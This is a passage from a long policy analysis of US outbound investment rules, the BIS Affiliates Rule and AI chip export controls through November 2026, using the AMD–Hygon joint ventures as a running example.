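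Work that would otherwise require only a notice is banned if the company doing it is on the Entity List or on one of several military and sanctions lists. For example, AMD could not buy more shares in Hygon's design company, because BIS has listed that company. For a joint venture, however, the rule applies this test to the venture itself, and a newly founded company is not on any list. Under a literal reading of the rule, an American firm that formed a new design venture with Hygon might only have to file a notice. The Treasury could argue that Hygon is also a covered foreign person and that its own listing is enough for a ban. In either case, the firm would need an export license to send Hygon any files subject to the EAR.

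### What a company has to know

A US person is liable only if it knew the relevant facts at the time of the deal. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and having "reason to know" it. The Treasury considers whether the investor made a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", including what it asked the Chinese side, which written assurances it sought, whether it checked public and commercial databases, and how it reacted to evasive answers.

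Investors wanted a fixed set of checks that would protect them from penalties. The Treasury refused and said it would consider all the circumstances of each deal. It also rejected a proposal to judge investors only on information they already had, because that could encourage them not to ask questions.

These disputes matter more to a fund buying a small stake than to a chip firm founding a venture, because the chip firm helps write the business plan and can hardly claim not to know that the venture will design processors.

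The timing of the test matters more for a venture, because the clause depends on what the firm knows when it enters. If the firm later discovers a fact that would have brought the deal under the rule, it must report it within 30 days. How the rule treats a later change of plan is less clear. AMD's ventures, for example, started with server processors and later added AI accelerators. Under the current rule, a new product line at an existing venture would not obviously count as a new "entrance", although AMD would have had to check the rule again before buying more shares or building new operations in China.

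### A design venture with shares

Suppose an American processor firm and a Chinese server maker set up a company in Shanghai. The Chinese partner contributes $200 million. The American firm contributes the source code for a server core, promises two years of help from its engineers, and receives 40 percent of the shares.

The firm is a US person, its partner is Chinese, and both know that the venture will design chips, so the rule covers the deal. Whether the rule bans the deal depends on the planned processor. An ordinary server processor like Zen is far below the limit in 3A090.a, so the firm only has to file a notice. The notice is due within 30 days after the completion date, when the firm first receives shares or any other right under the deal. The chief executive or a delegate must certify that the notice is accurate, and the Treasury may then ask questions or request documents.

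The Treasury cannot use the notice to stop the venture, because it can undo only banned deals and this one is legal. If the rule had existed in 2016, AMD would have had to report its ventures with THATIC. The notice would have added little to the briefings AMD says it gave, and the Pentagon could not have used it to block the deal.

The rule is much stricter if the venture plans to design an AI chip above the limit. The restriction depends on the chip that the venture designs, so the American firm could not join even if it contributed only an old memory controller that needed no export license. For this kind of venture, the program does restrict the older know-how that worried Congress in 2018.

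### The same designs without shares

Now suppose the American firm takes no shares. It licenses the core to the Chinese server maker for a fixed fee and a royalty on each chip, sends the same source code, and promises the same two years of help.

An IP license is not one of the six kinds of deal. A royalty pays for the use of the design and gives the licensor no stake in the licensee. In its advance notice of August 2023, an early outline of the rule, the Treasury said it did not intend to cover IP licensing unless a license contained an element of a covered deal or was part of an effort to evade the rule.

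The preamble to the final rule also supports the view that the engineers' help falls outside the rule. One commenter had argued that the Treasury was really trying to regulate access to expertise, which the emergency powers law behind the program protects as an exchange of information. The Treasury answered that it did not regulate the export of information and that giving access to expertise "is not a covered transaction". The five FAQ answers it published in December 2025 did not change this, since they dealt with share purchases and other financial services.

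The American firm therefore has nothing to file under the outbound investment rules, but it still needs an export license if the control list covers the code or the advice, as it would for the venture.

Small changes to the contract can alter the result:

| What the American firm receives or does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A fee and a royalty | Not covered |
| A fee and an option to buy shares in a company that already designs chips | Covered, because the option can turn into shares |
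| A fee, plus a loan to that company repaid partly from its profits | Covered, because the loan resembles an investment |
| A fee, plus a new subsidiary in Shanghai that helps design the chip | The license is not covered, but opening the subsidiary probably is |
| A share of profits and a vote on a joint management committee, without a new company | Unclear, because the rule does not define "joint venture" |

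For a server processor, the rule gives firms only a weak reason to choose a license over shares. Filing a notice costs little, and shares can be worth a lot, as AMD's stake in the design company apparently still is. A firm that chose the license would also give up its shareholder votes, and it could reject design changes, as AMD could at HMC, only if the contract allowed it.

The reason to license is stronger for an AI chip, because the Treasury's rule would allow only the license. In practice, though, the EAR would probably stop the firm from sending the design. Contributing the older memory controller to an AI chip venture in return for shares is illegal, but licensing it to the same Chinese company may be legal, unless the company is on the Entity List or one of BIS's end-use rules applies.

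The clause that Congress dropped in 2018 would have treated the two deals alike, because it covered IP and support whether or not the American firm received shares.

### Why the Treasury kept the rule narrow

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, accepted the security aim of the 2023 order but asked for rules that would let its members compete on equal terms and keep access to the Chinese market. The Treasury summarized the comments on its 2024 draft without naming the commenters. One argued, as the association had, that national security depends on a healthy American chip industry. Others wanted the Treasury to drop the notice requirement or thought the whole rule too broad. According to the Congressional Research Service, some business groups liked the program's targeted approach but worried that foreign firms would take any business Americans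 lost.

IBM's argument against the 2017 bill, that American firms would lose sales to foreign rivals, is weaker against a filing requirement. An American firm can still set up a venture for ordinary server processors, and filing a form does not lose it sales. The argument has more force against the bans, because Arm could join a venture that AMD could not. Allies may eventually adopt similar rules. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' outbound investments in chips, AI and quantum technology, but it did not require them to restrict any.

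The Treasury said it wanted to preserve an open investment policy and avoid unintended damage to the wider economy. It therefore focused on investments likely to bring a Chinese company both money and "intangible benefits". Its examples were prestige, help with management, contacts with investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and easier financing. It expected the notices to show where American money was going and to help it decide on later rules.

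That reasoning suits venture capital better than chip ventures. AMD's partners wanted a processor design and engineers' help, not money. The Treasury's examples of intangible benefits don't include technology, presumably because the program is meant to complement export controls, as the CFIUS rules were in 2016.

For the same reason, the rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, which bring a company little help beyond money. An American fund can buy Hygon's shares on the Shanghai exchange without breaking this rule, even though Hygon is on the Entity List.

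### A hundred notices and one penalty

The Treasury received about 100 notices concerning chip and AI companies in the program's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Those who filed included venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. The Treasury's partial list mentions no chip companies, though some may have filed. It has not published the notices, so nobody outside the government can tell whether any reported a design venture.

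The first penalty also concerned a financial investor. In April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi, whose group includes the startup investor Plug and Play, did not report the deal, and the Treasury fined it $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The fine dates from July 2026, but the Treasury did not announce it until October 7, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

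The fine was more than twice the investment, which shows that the Treasury takes missing notices seriously even when the deal is small and a foreign subsidiary made it. Deliberate violations can bring much harsher punishment, up to $1 million in fines and, for individuals, 20 years in prison, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile.

### The 2025 Act

Congress wrote the program into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Until then, a president could have ended the program by revoking the executive order. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) explains that ending it now would effectively require Congress's approval, though the Act expires after seven years.

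The Act keeps the two tiers and most of the definitions. It adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, including supercomputing, to the original three sectors of chips, AI and quantum technology. It also extends the program from China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The added countries matter little for chip ventures, because American sanctions already prevented most investment in the first four.

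Congress also authorized $150 million a year for the program in fiscal 2026 and 2027, according to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*. That is more than Gary Hufbauer's 2018 estimate for a wider CFIUS, which would have reviewed individual deals.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's summary, the Act's joint venture clause covers a venture with a "covered foreign person", while the current rule covers a venture with any Chinese person and then treats that partner as covered. The difference could matter for a partner like THATIC, which might have had no chip business of its own when it signed with AMD. Read strictly, the Act's clause would exclude such a venture unless the new regulations keep the current approach. The American firm might still have to report the deal, because the Act separately covers buying shares and setting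 up new operations in China.

### The regulations proposed in October 2026

The Act gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations, which puts the deadline at March 13, 2027. The current rule stays in force until then. The Treasury published its proposal on October 22, 2026, with comments due by December 7, and had not issued a final version by early December.

The largest changes concern AI and biotechnology. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the Treasury would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". The current rule bans investment in AI developers only if their systems have certain military or surveillance uses or took very large amounts of computing power to train. The proposal would also ban investment in biotechnology,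 a sector the Act does not name. The research firm Rhodium Group called the bans "uncharacteristically broad" for the second Trump administration in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

Another change could affect processor ventures more directly. The Treasury would ban otherwise notifiable investments in companies on the 1260H List, the Pentagon's list of companies it considers tied to the Chinese military. An American firm could then be barred from buying into an ordinary chip designer because of the designer's military links, even if the designer was not on the Entity List. The new regulations would apply only above $50,000 (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, Associated Press), but a processor design is worth far more than that.

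### Could the Treasury add IP licenses?

The Act gives the Treasury more room to cover IP licenses than the executive order did. After consulting congressional committees and the public, the Treasury may add any other type of transaction that contributes to the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a listed country. The program's legal basis has also moved to the Defense Production Act, so the emergency powers law's protection for information may be less of an obstacle to covering licenses.

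Congress also appears to have considered technology contracts. The Act exempts various dealings that are secondary to an investment, and its list closely follows the one in the Treasury's 2023 notice. Both lists include supply contracts, bank lending, payment processing and credit ratings. But the Act's list leaves out IP licensing, and its exemption for contracts does not cover those "for technology transfer or technical knowledge transfer".

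The Treasury's outbound investment program does not cover an IP license on its own, so such a license needs no exemption. But a firm forming a joint venture probably cannot treat the accompanying license as a separate, exempt contract. To cover standalone licenses, the Treasury would have to list them as a new type of transaction.

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that investment can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". By that reasoning, a license that transfers technology without any investment deserves the same scrutiny. To regulate such licenses, the Treasury would have to write a definition that covers a deal like AMD's but not the ready-made circuit designs that American firms such as Synopsys routinely license to chipmakers, a problem IBM raised in 2018.

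## The Affiliates Rule and part-owned companies

A newly founded joint venture is not on any government list, even if its Chinese parent is. The outbound investment rules may leave this gap open, and the Entity List had the same gap for most of its history. An exporter could supply a listed company's subsidiary unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too. On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China. For AI chips, BIS uses a different test, based on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

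### The "legally distinct" standard

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the text of the new rule, describes the agency's older approach. The restrictions on a listed company covered its branches in the same country, even those that traded under another name, because a branch is legally part of the company. They did not cover its subsidiaries, which are separate companies. An exporter needed a license to supply a subsidiary only if the control list required one or the goods were really meant for the listed parent.

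A listing also applied only in the country where BIS had listed the company, with three exceptions. If a listed Chinese company had a sales office in Malaysia, an exporter could supply that office unless BIS had listed it separately or there were signs that the goods would go on to China.

BIS listed subsidiaries individually, as in 2019, when it added HMC and the design company alongside Sugon and THATIC. Each addition required a vote by officials from several departments and a notice in the Federal Register. The owner could respond by registering another company, and BIS complained that it had to keep publishing new rules to catch up.

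### How BIS counts the shares

The Affiliates Rule applies to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. The listed parties can be on the Entity List, on a separate Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of military end users, or under certain Treasury sanctions. Exports to the affiliate need the same licenses as exports to its listed owner, in every foreign country. When BIS announced the rule, it noted that exporters can always apply for a license, but BIS generally presumes that it will refuse.

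In one of BIS's worked examples, a listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and a listed Company B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C. Exporters need a license to send A anything subject to the EAR, but they need one for B only if the item is on the control list. A's stricter requirement applies to exports to C, and it would apply even if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35 percent.

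The rule also covers Company D, which is half owned by C, even though A and B's indirect share of D is only 25 percent. Once C reaches the threshold, BIS counts all of C's shares in D rather than multiplying percentages down the chain of companies.

A small shareholder can therefore determine which export restrictions apply to a company. Cleary Gottlieb gave its clients the example of a company in which a listed military end user owns 45 percent and a party on the Entity List owns 10 percent. The stricter Entity List terms apply to the whole company. If the 10 percent owner is one of the listed Huawei companies, some foreign-made goods could also need an export license, because the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule would apply.

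If listed parties own less than 50 percent of a company, the restrictions do not apply to it automatically. But BIS treats a significant minority stake, or directors who sit on both boards, as a "red flag" that goods might be diverted to the listed owner, and the exporter must investigate further. If the exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it must resolve that uncertainty or apply for an export license, unless an exception applies. BIS can still list a company below the threshold by name, and it can exempt one above it. It has also asked the public whether 50 percent is too high.

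### The temporary license for joint ventures

BIS eased the start of the rule with a temporary general license, which let exporters make certain deliveries without applying for permission. It covered deliveries to newly restricted affiliates in a group of mostly allied countries. It also covered deliveries to a restricted affiliate almost anywhere, including China, if the affiliate was a joint venture with an unlisted company headquartered in the United States or one of those countries.

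AMD's venture in Chengdu would have qualified for the permission if BIS had not already listed it by name. The permission was due to expire on December 1, 2025, but BIS suspended the whole rule three weeks earlier. The Affiliates Rule has therefore hardly applied to joint ventures with American partners.

### The AMD shares as an example

Hygon, the Chinese parent, owns 70 percent of the design company and 49 percent of HMC, so its stakes in the two ventures with AMD happen to fall on either side of the 50 percent threshold. The Affiliates Rule makes no difference to either venture, because BIS has listed both by name. The table shows how the rule would apply to them, and to two other shareholdings, if it were in force and BIS had listed only the owner in each case.

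| Listed owner | Part-owned company | Stake | Result under the Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | Design company | 70 percent | Restricted |
| Hygon | HMC | 49 percent | Not restricted, but a red flag |
| Sugon | Hygon | About 36 percent in 2019 | Not restricted, but a red flag |
| Tongfu | AMD's former packaging plants | 85 percent | Restricted |

AMD would have needed an export license to send a file to the design company, but not to send an uncontrolled file to HMC, which held the processor design. HMC would have needed an export license to pass American files on to the design company or to Hygon, and probably to deliver chips made in the United States. These requirements would have disrupted the business. AMD's engineers could have kept teaching HMC's engineers, as long as AMD was satisfied that HMC was not passing the material on.

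A future venture could set its ownership percentages to avoid the Affiliates Rule, although AMD did not have that reason for its 51 percent stake, which it chose nine years before the rule. To bring the design company below the threshold, Hygon would have to sell just over 20 percent of it. Hygon would give up about $100 million a year in earnings, based on 2025 figures, but would receive the sale price. It would also want a buyer it could trust.

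Sugon held a majority of Hygon only if its shares were added to those of two funds run by former Sugon staff. The Affiliates Rule adds up only the shares of listed parties, so if BIS had listed only Sugon, the funds' shares would not have counted. An exporter who checked the share register would probably have put Sugon's stake below 50 percent, and BIS would still have had to list Hygon by name to restrict exports to it.

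The rule uses ownership shares, which are a rough guide to who controls a company. AMD said it could not direct HMC alone despite its majority. Hygon, with 49 percent, lists HMC as a subsidiary, which a company normally does only if it has control. A fixed percentage is much easier for an exporter to apply than a test of control like the one CFIUS uses, but it is also easier to avoid. BIS can individually list companies that avoid the rule, but that is the slow method the rule was meant to replace.

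The rule would matter most for Tongfu, which is not on the Entity List. If BIS listed Tongfu today, the restrictions would not apply to the two packaging plants until BIS listed them too. Under the Affiliates Rule, listing Tongfu would immediately restrict both plants, including the one in Malaysia, unless BIS exempted them.

### Suspended in exchange for rare earths

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first announced the suspension in a television interview on October 30, 2025, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. BIS made it official on November 10. The deal was with China, but BIS suspended the rule for the affiliates of listed companies everywhere, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues.

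The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out what each side promised. China would suspend the export controls on rare earths it had announced on October 9, ten days after the Affiliates Rule. It would also issue general permits for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. It promised to end its investigations of American chip companies, allow exports from the chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese factories, and buy at least 25 million tons of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

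The United States also gave up some tariffs and measures against Chinese shipping, so it is hard to say exactly what it got in return for suspending the Affiliates Rule. Egan and colleagues pair the suspension with that of China's rare earth controls, which lasts for the same period. That seems right, since each government was suspending a new export control that worried the other, much as they had done with chip-design software and magnets that summer.

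The trade may have been worth making, but it is hard to reconcile with BIS's own reasoning. In September 2025 BIS wrote that the legally distinct standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security", and in November it went back to that standard.

Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce on September 23, 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent said they wanted to see whether they could do "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on November 9, keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until January 10, 2027. BIS deferred the public comments on the original rule to later rulemaking, so it has not yet answered objections to the 50 percent threshold.

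China also extended its side of the truce. Until January 10, it will keep waiving some controls on critical minerals and hold off on measures against 27 listings of American firms, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States stays suspended until January 27, according to Wang (2026) in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but AI chips and export controls were still in dispute afterwards, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

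If BIS takes no further action, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again when the suspension ends. The temporary license for joint ventures may not return, because its expiry date has passed.

### The headquarters test for AI chips

Since November 2023, BIS has required an export license to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the company itself is located and does not depend on the percentage of shares the parent owns. It covers a Chinese firm's new subsidiary in Singapore, for example, even if neither company is on the Entity List. In November 2026, BIS applied the same test to companies that use AI chips remotely (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

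The test covers far more companies than the Affiliates Rule but far fewer products. It would not stop AMD from sending an ordinary server processor design to a Chinese-owned company abroad. The test is also less clear for a true joint venture. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* on May 31, 2026, but did not explain how to identify the ultimate parent of a company with two equal owners.

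The guidance started a dispute about what the law had been for the previous year. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new section, as part of a worldwide license requirement. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but it did not say whether the older requirement on Chinese-owned buyers, now in the same section, still applied. A year later BIS said the older requirement had applied throughout.

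Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters reported the guidance as a move to close a potential loophole. It came two days after the date on an anonymous paper titled "The floodgates have quietly opened". In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies treated the guidance as an admission that BIS had failed to regulate these sales. Several lawyers disagreed. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes the 2023 requirement as still fully in force, and Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reports that trade lawyers also called the guidance a clarification.

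Even Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the sales had been legal, Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. Some believed that the May 2025 decisions had made them legal until the guidance came out. A BIS official said the loophole had never existed. The question mattered mainly to companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers, because Nvidia and AMD were each under their own restrictions on selling to Chinese customers anywhere. Some exporters had kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba in Malaysia, so at least part of the industry thought the requirement still applied.

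BIS has the better legal argument, since it had paused only the new parts of the Diffusion Rule and this requirement dated from 2023. But it had stopped enforcing most of the section that now contained the requirement, and had then said nothing for a year. An exporter could honestly have been unsure whether the requirement still applied, and BIS might find it hard to penalize an exporter for a sale made in that period.

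The number of chips that went to Chinese-owned buyers this way is unknown. One industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that it was hundreds of thousands, while Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened. BIS told genuine data center operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice. Burnham took this as a hint that illegal sales had occurred, but BIS might have said it as a precaution. He also cited reports that the Chinese military had kept buying Nvidia chips, but those reports do not show that the chips came through overseas subsidiaries.

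### Compliance costs and evasion

BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to produce 245 more export license applications and 35 more appeals a year. It estimated that an application takes about half an hour to submit and an appeal 15 hours, or roughly 650 hours a year across all companies. This total leaves out most of the burden, because an exporter has to check who owns its foreign customers even when no license turns out to be needed, and the government's public screening list would no longer include every restricted company.

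BIS was only partly right to argue that companies already do these checks because the Treasury has long used a 50 percent rule for sanctions. Cleary Gottlieb points out that the Treasury generally adds together only owners under the same type of sanction, while BIS combines owners from different lists. Exporters are strictly liable, so one that unknowingly supplies a restricted affiliate still breaks the rule, although what it knew affects the penalty. Cautious exporters will probably turn away some harmless customers whose owners they cannot trace.

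The cost of checking ownership depends heavily on the kind of business. A distributor with thousands of customers would have to trace the owners of many small private companies, some of them in countries with poor ownership records. A chip firm that founds a joint venture negotiates the shares itself, so it has almost nothing to look up.

The old standard made evasion very easy, because a listed company could buy through a new subsidiary that it wholly owned. Under the Affiliates Rule, it has to give up more than half of the subsidiary or hide its ownership. Both are possible, but riskier than registering a new subsidiary. BIS could reduce the burden on exporters by publishing the names of affiliates it has already identified, which it said it might do.

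The suspension weakens the case for the rule in two ways. First, Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* advised exporters and banks to use the pause to improve their screening, so some are paying to prepare for a rule that may never return. Second, by January 2027 listed companies will have had more than fifteen months to reduce their shareholdings below 50 percent.

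## AI chip controls from 2022 to November 2026

BIS has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. For most of that time, Chinese companies could still rent time on these chips in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. BIS controlled the shipment of the chips but not the sale of their computing time. The 2016 joint ventures relied on a similar gap, because CFIUS could review the purchase of an American chip company but not an IP license from it.

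On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring export licenses for chips used for large rentals. The same rule made it much harder for Chinese design companies, including joint ventures, to have advanced chips made abroad.

### How BIS measures an AI chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

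MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula doubles this figure because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Chipmakers normally advertise the doubled figure, so a chip's TPP is roughly its advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. BIS uses the highest result across all the bit lengths a chip supports, and ignores the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

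Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but these are half as long, so its TPP is the same.

The main limit covers a data center chip if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The density test makes it harder to avoid the limit by dividing one large processor into several small ones. A lower tier covers some slower data center chips.

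| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, trillions | TPP | Export license for China under the control list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI60 (2018) | 29.5 | 472 | Not under the AI chip limits |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Not under the AI chip limits |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Required |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Required |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Required |

The first version of the limit, in October 2022, covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, whose TPP is 32 points below the lower tier's limit of 2,400. BIS stopped sales of the H20 in 2025 by sending Nvidia a letter. Nvidia's approach was similar to AMD's in 2016, when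 AMD gave its Chinese partners a core with slower floating-point units.

### Sharing the design of an AI chip

Since October 2022, the technology for developing or producing these AI chips has needed a license for export to China, as the chips themselves do. An American firm would therefore need a license to give a Chinese joint venture the source code for a current AI accelerator, or to send engineers to explain it. The outbound investment rules would also ban the firm from taking shares in the venture.

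BIS has relaxed its policy on finished chips but apparently not on designs. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell some AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the H200 as an example of an eligible product. The change covers hardware exported from the United States. Nvidia could therefore get permission to sell a Chinese company thousands of H200s but still have little chance of getting permission to share the chip's design.

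The EAR's restriction on technology covers only information that is particularly responsible for a chip's controlled performance. The design of the calculating units would qualify, but the design of an old memory controller that also works in ordinary processors might not. BIS's 2023 rule also exempted deemed exports from this control, so a company would not need an export license under it to let a Chinese engineer study an AI chip's design in a Texas office.

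Older accelerators are a larger gap in the controls. AMD has not said which graphics processor it licensed to Hygon's ventures, but its fastest accelerator at the end of 2018, the MI60, had a TPP of about a tenth of the main limit. The AI chip controls would not stop an American firm from sharing a design of that age today. The firm might still need an export license under 3E002, the entry for processor cores, if BIS decided that the entry covered graphics processors because of their floating-point units.

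### The foundry due diligence rule

A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip needs a factory to make it, and the best factories belong to foreign foundries. Since 2022, these foundries have needed an export license to deliver chips above the performance limit to China, because they use American equipment. But a foundry often can't tell how fast a customer's chip will be. Its contract may forbid it from studying the design files, and another company may later combine several modest chips in one package.

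In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI accelerator, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

Three months later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging firm must now presume that a logic chip is over the main AI limit if its factory process is at 16/14 nanometers or below, or uses non-planar transistors. This includes most modern phone and server processors. The firm could overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

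- The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list or meets its conditions for an "authorized" designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging firm on BIS's approved list packages the chip and confirms the count.

BIS chose transistor counts and factory processes because foundries and packaging firms can check them. The limit of 30 billion transistors is well below the H100's 80 billion but still allows many ordinary processors. Under an earlier warning sign, foundries had to look more closely at chips with over 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but BIS had concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the AI limit.

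The approved list began with 33 designers, including AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and the packaging list began with 24 firms. Companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there cannot join either list, which rules out Tongfu. BIS thinks such companies could be heavily pressured to give foundries false information.

An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of two groups of mostly allied countries, with no Chinese parent and no base in China. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. This status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have had to apply for the approved list to keep the status, and would have lost it 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April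 date to December 31, 2026, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications.

Until November 2026, a Chinese design venture could still use a foreign foundry for chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, as long as neither it nor its owners were under other restrictions. It could not become an approved or authorized designer, but the foundry or an approved packaging firm could confirm that its chips were under the limit.

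### Why renting was legal

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley sets out the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A cloud customer sends data and receives results, but the chips stay where they are. BIS similarly concluded that a foreign customer could use software running on an American server without an export taking place, provided the customer could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

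These opinions made sense when most cloud customers rented ordinary servers, but they became much harder to defend once a Chinese company could train an AI model on thousands of chips that no exporter could legally send it. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the same generation as the B200, in an Indonesian data center.

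BIS left its 2009 opinion in place and addressed chip rentals through conditions on the chips' export licenses. Withdrawing the opinion and declaring that renting out a chip was an export might have brought every cloud service in the world under the EAR. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this approach narrows the old position considerably without overturning it.

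### The remote access rule

BIS released the rule during a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales that involved the company's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Commerce Department had been working on it for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

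BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an export license to send AI chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

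A volume is significant above 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips:

- H100 or H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333

INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about 83 million TPP if they performed like B200s, nearly seven times the threshold. But a rental below the threshold can still be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a company using 758 of them, just under the threshold, could in principle repeat the training in about five months. The leading models of 2026 take far more computing power to train than V3 did.

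According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together data centers that are networked to work as one, so a company cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing its rental between two buildings. The threshold apparently applies separately to data centers that do not share work. A Chinese company could therefore rent from several, though it would struggle to train one large model that way.

The rule also applies if a data center buys chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. The owner or operator then needs an export license even though no chip has moved, because this change of use is an in-country transfer under the EAR. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions".

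BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that shopping and social media sites show their users, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat. But a company can run recommendations and train AI models on the same chips, and a data center operator may not be able to tell which a customer is doing.

Chips inside the United States also appear to fall outside the new control. The control applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company involves none of these. BIS describes it as a control on overseas data centers.

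### Five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

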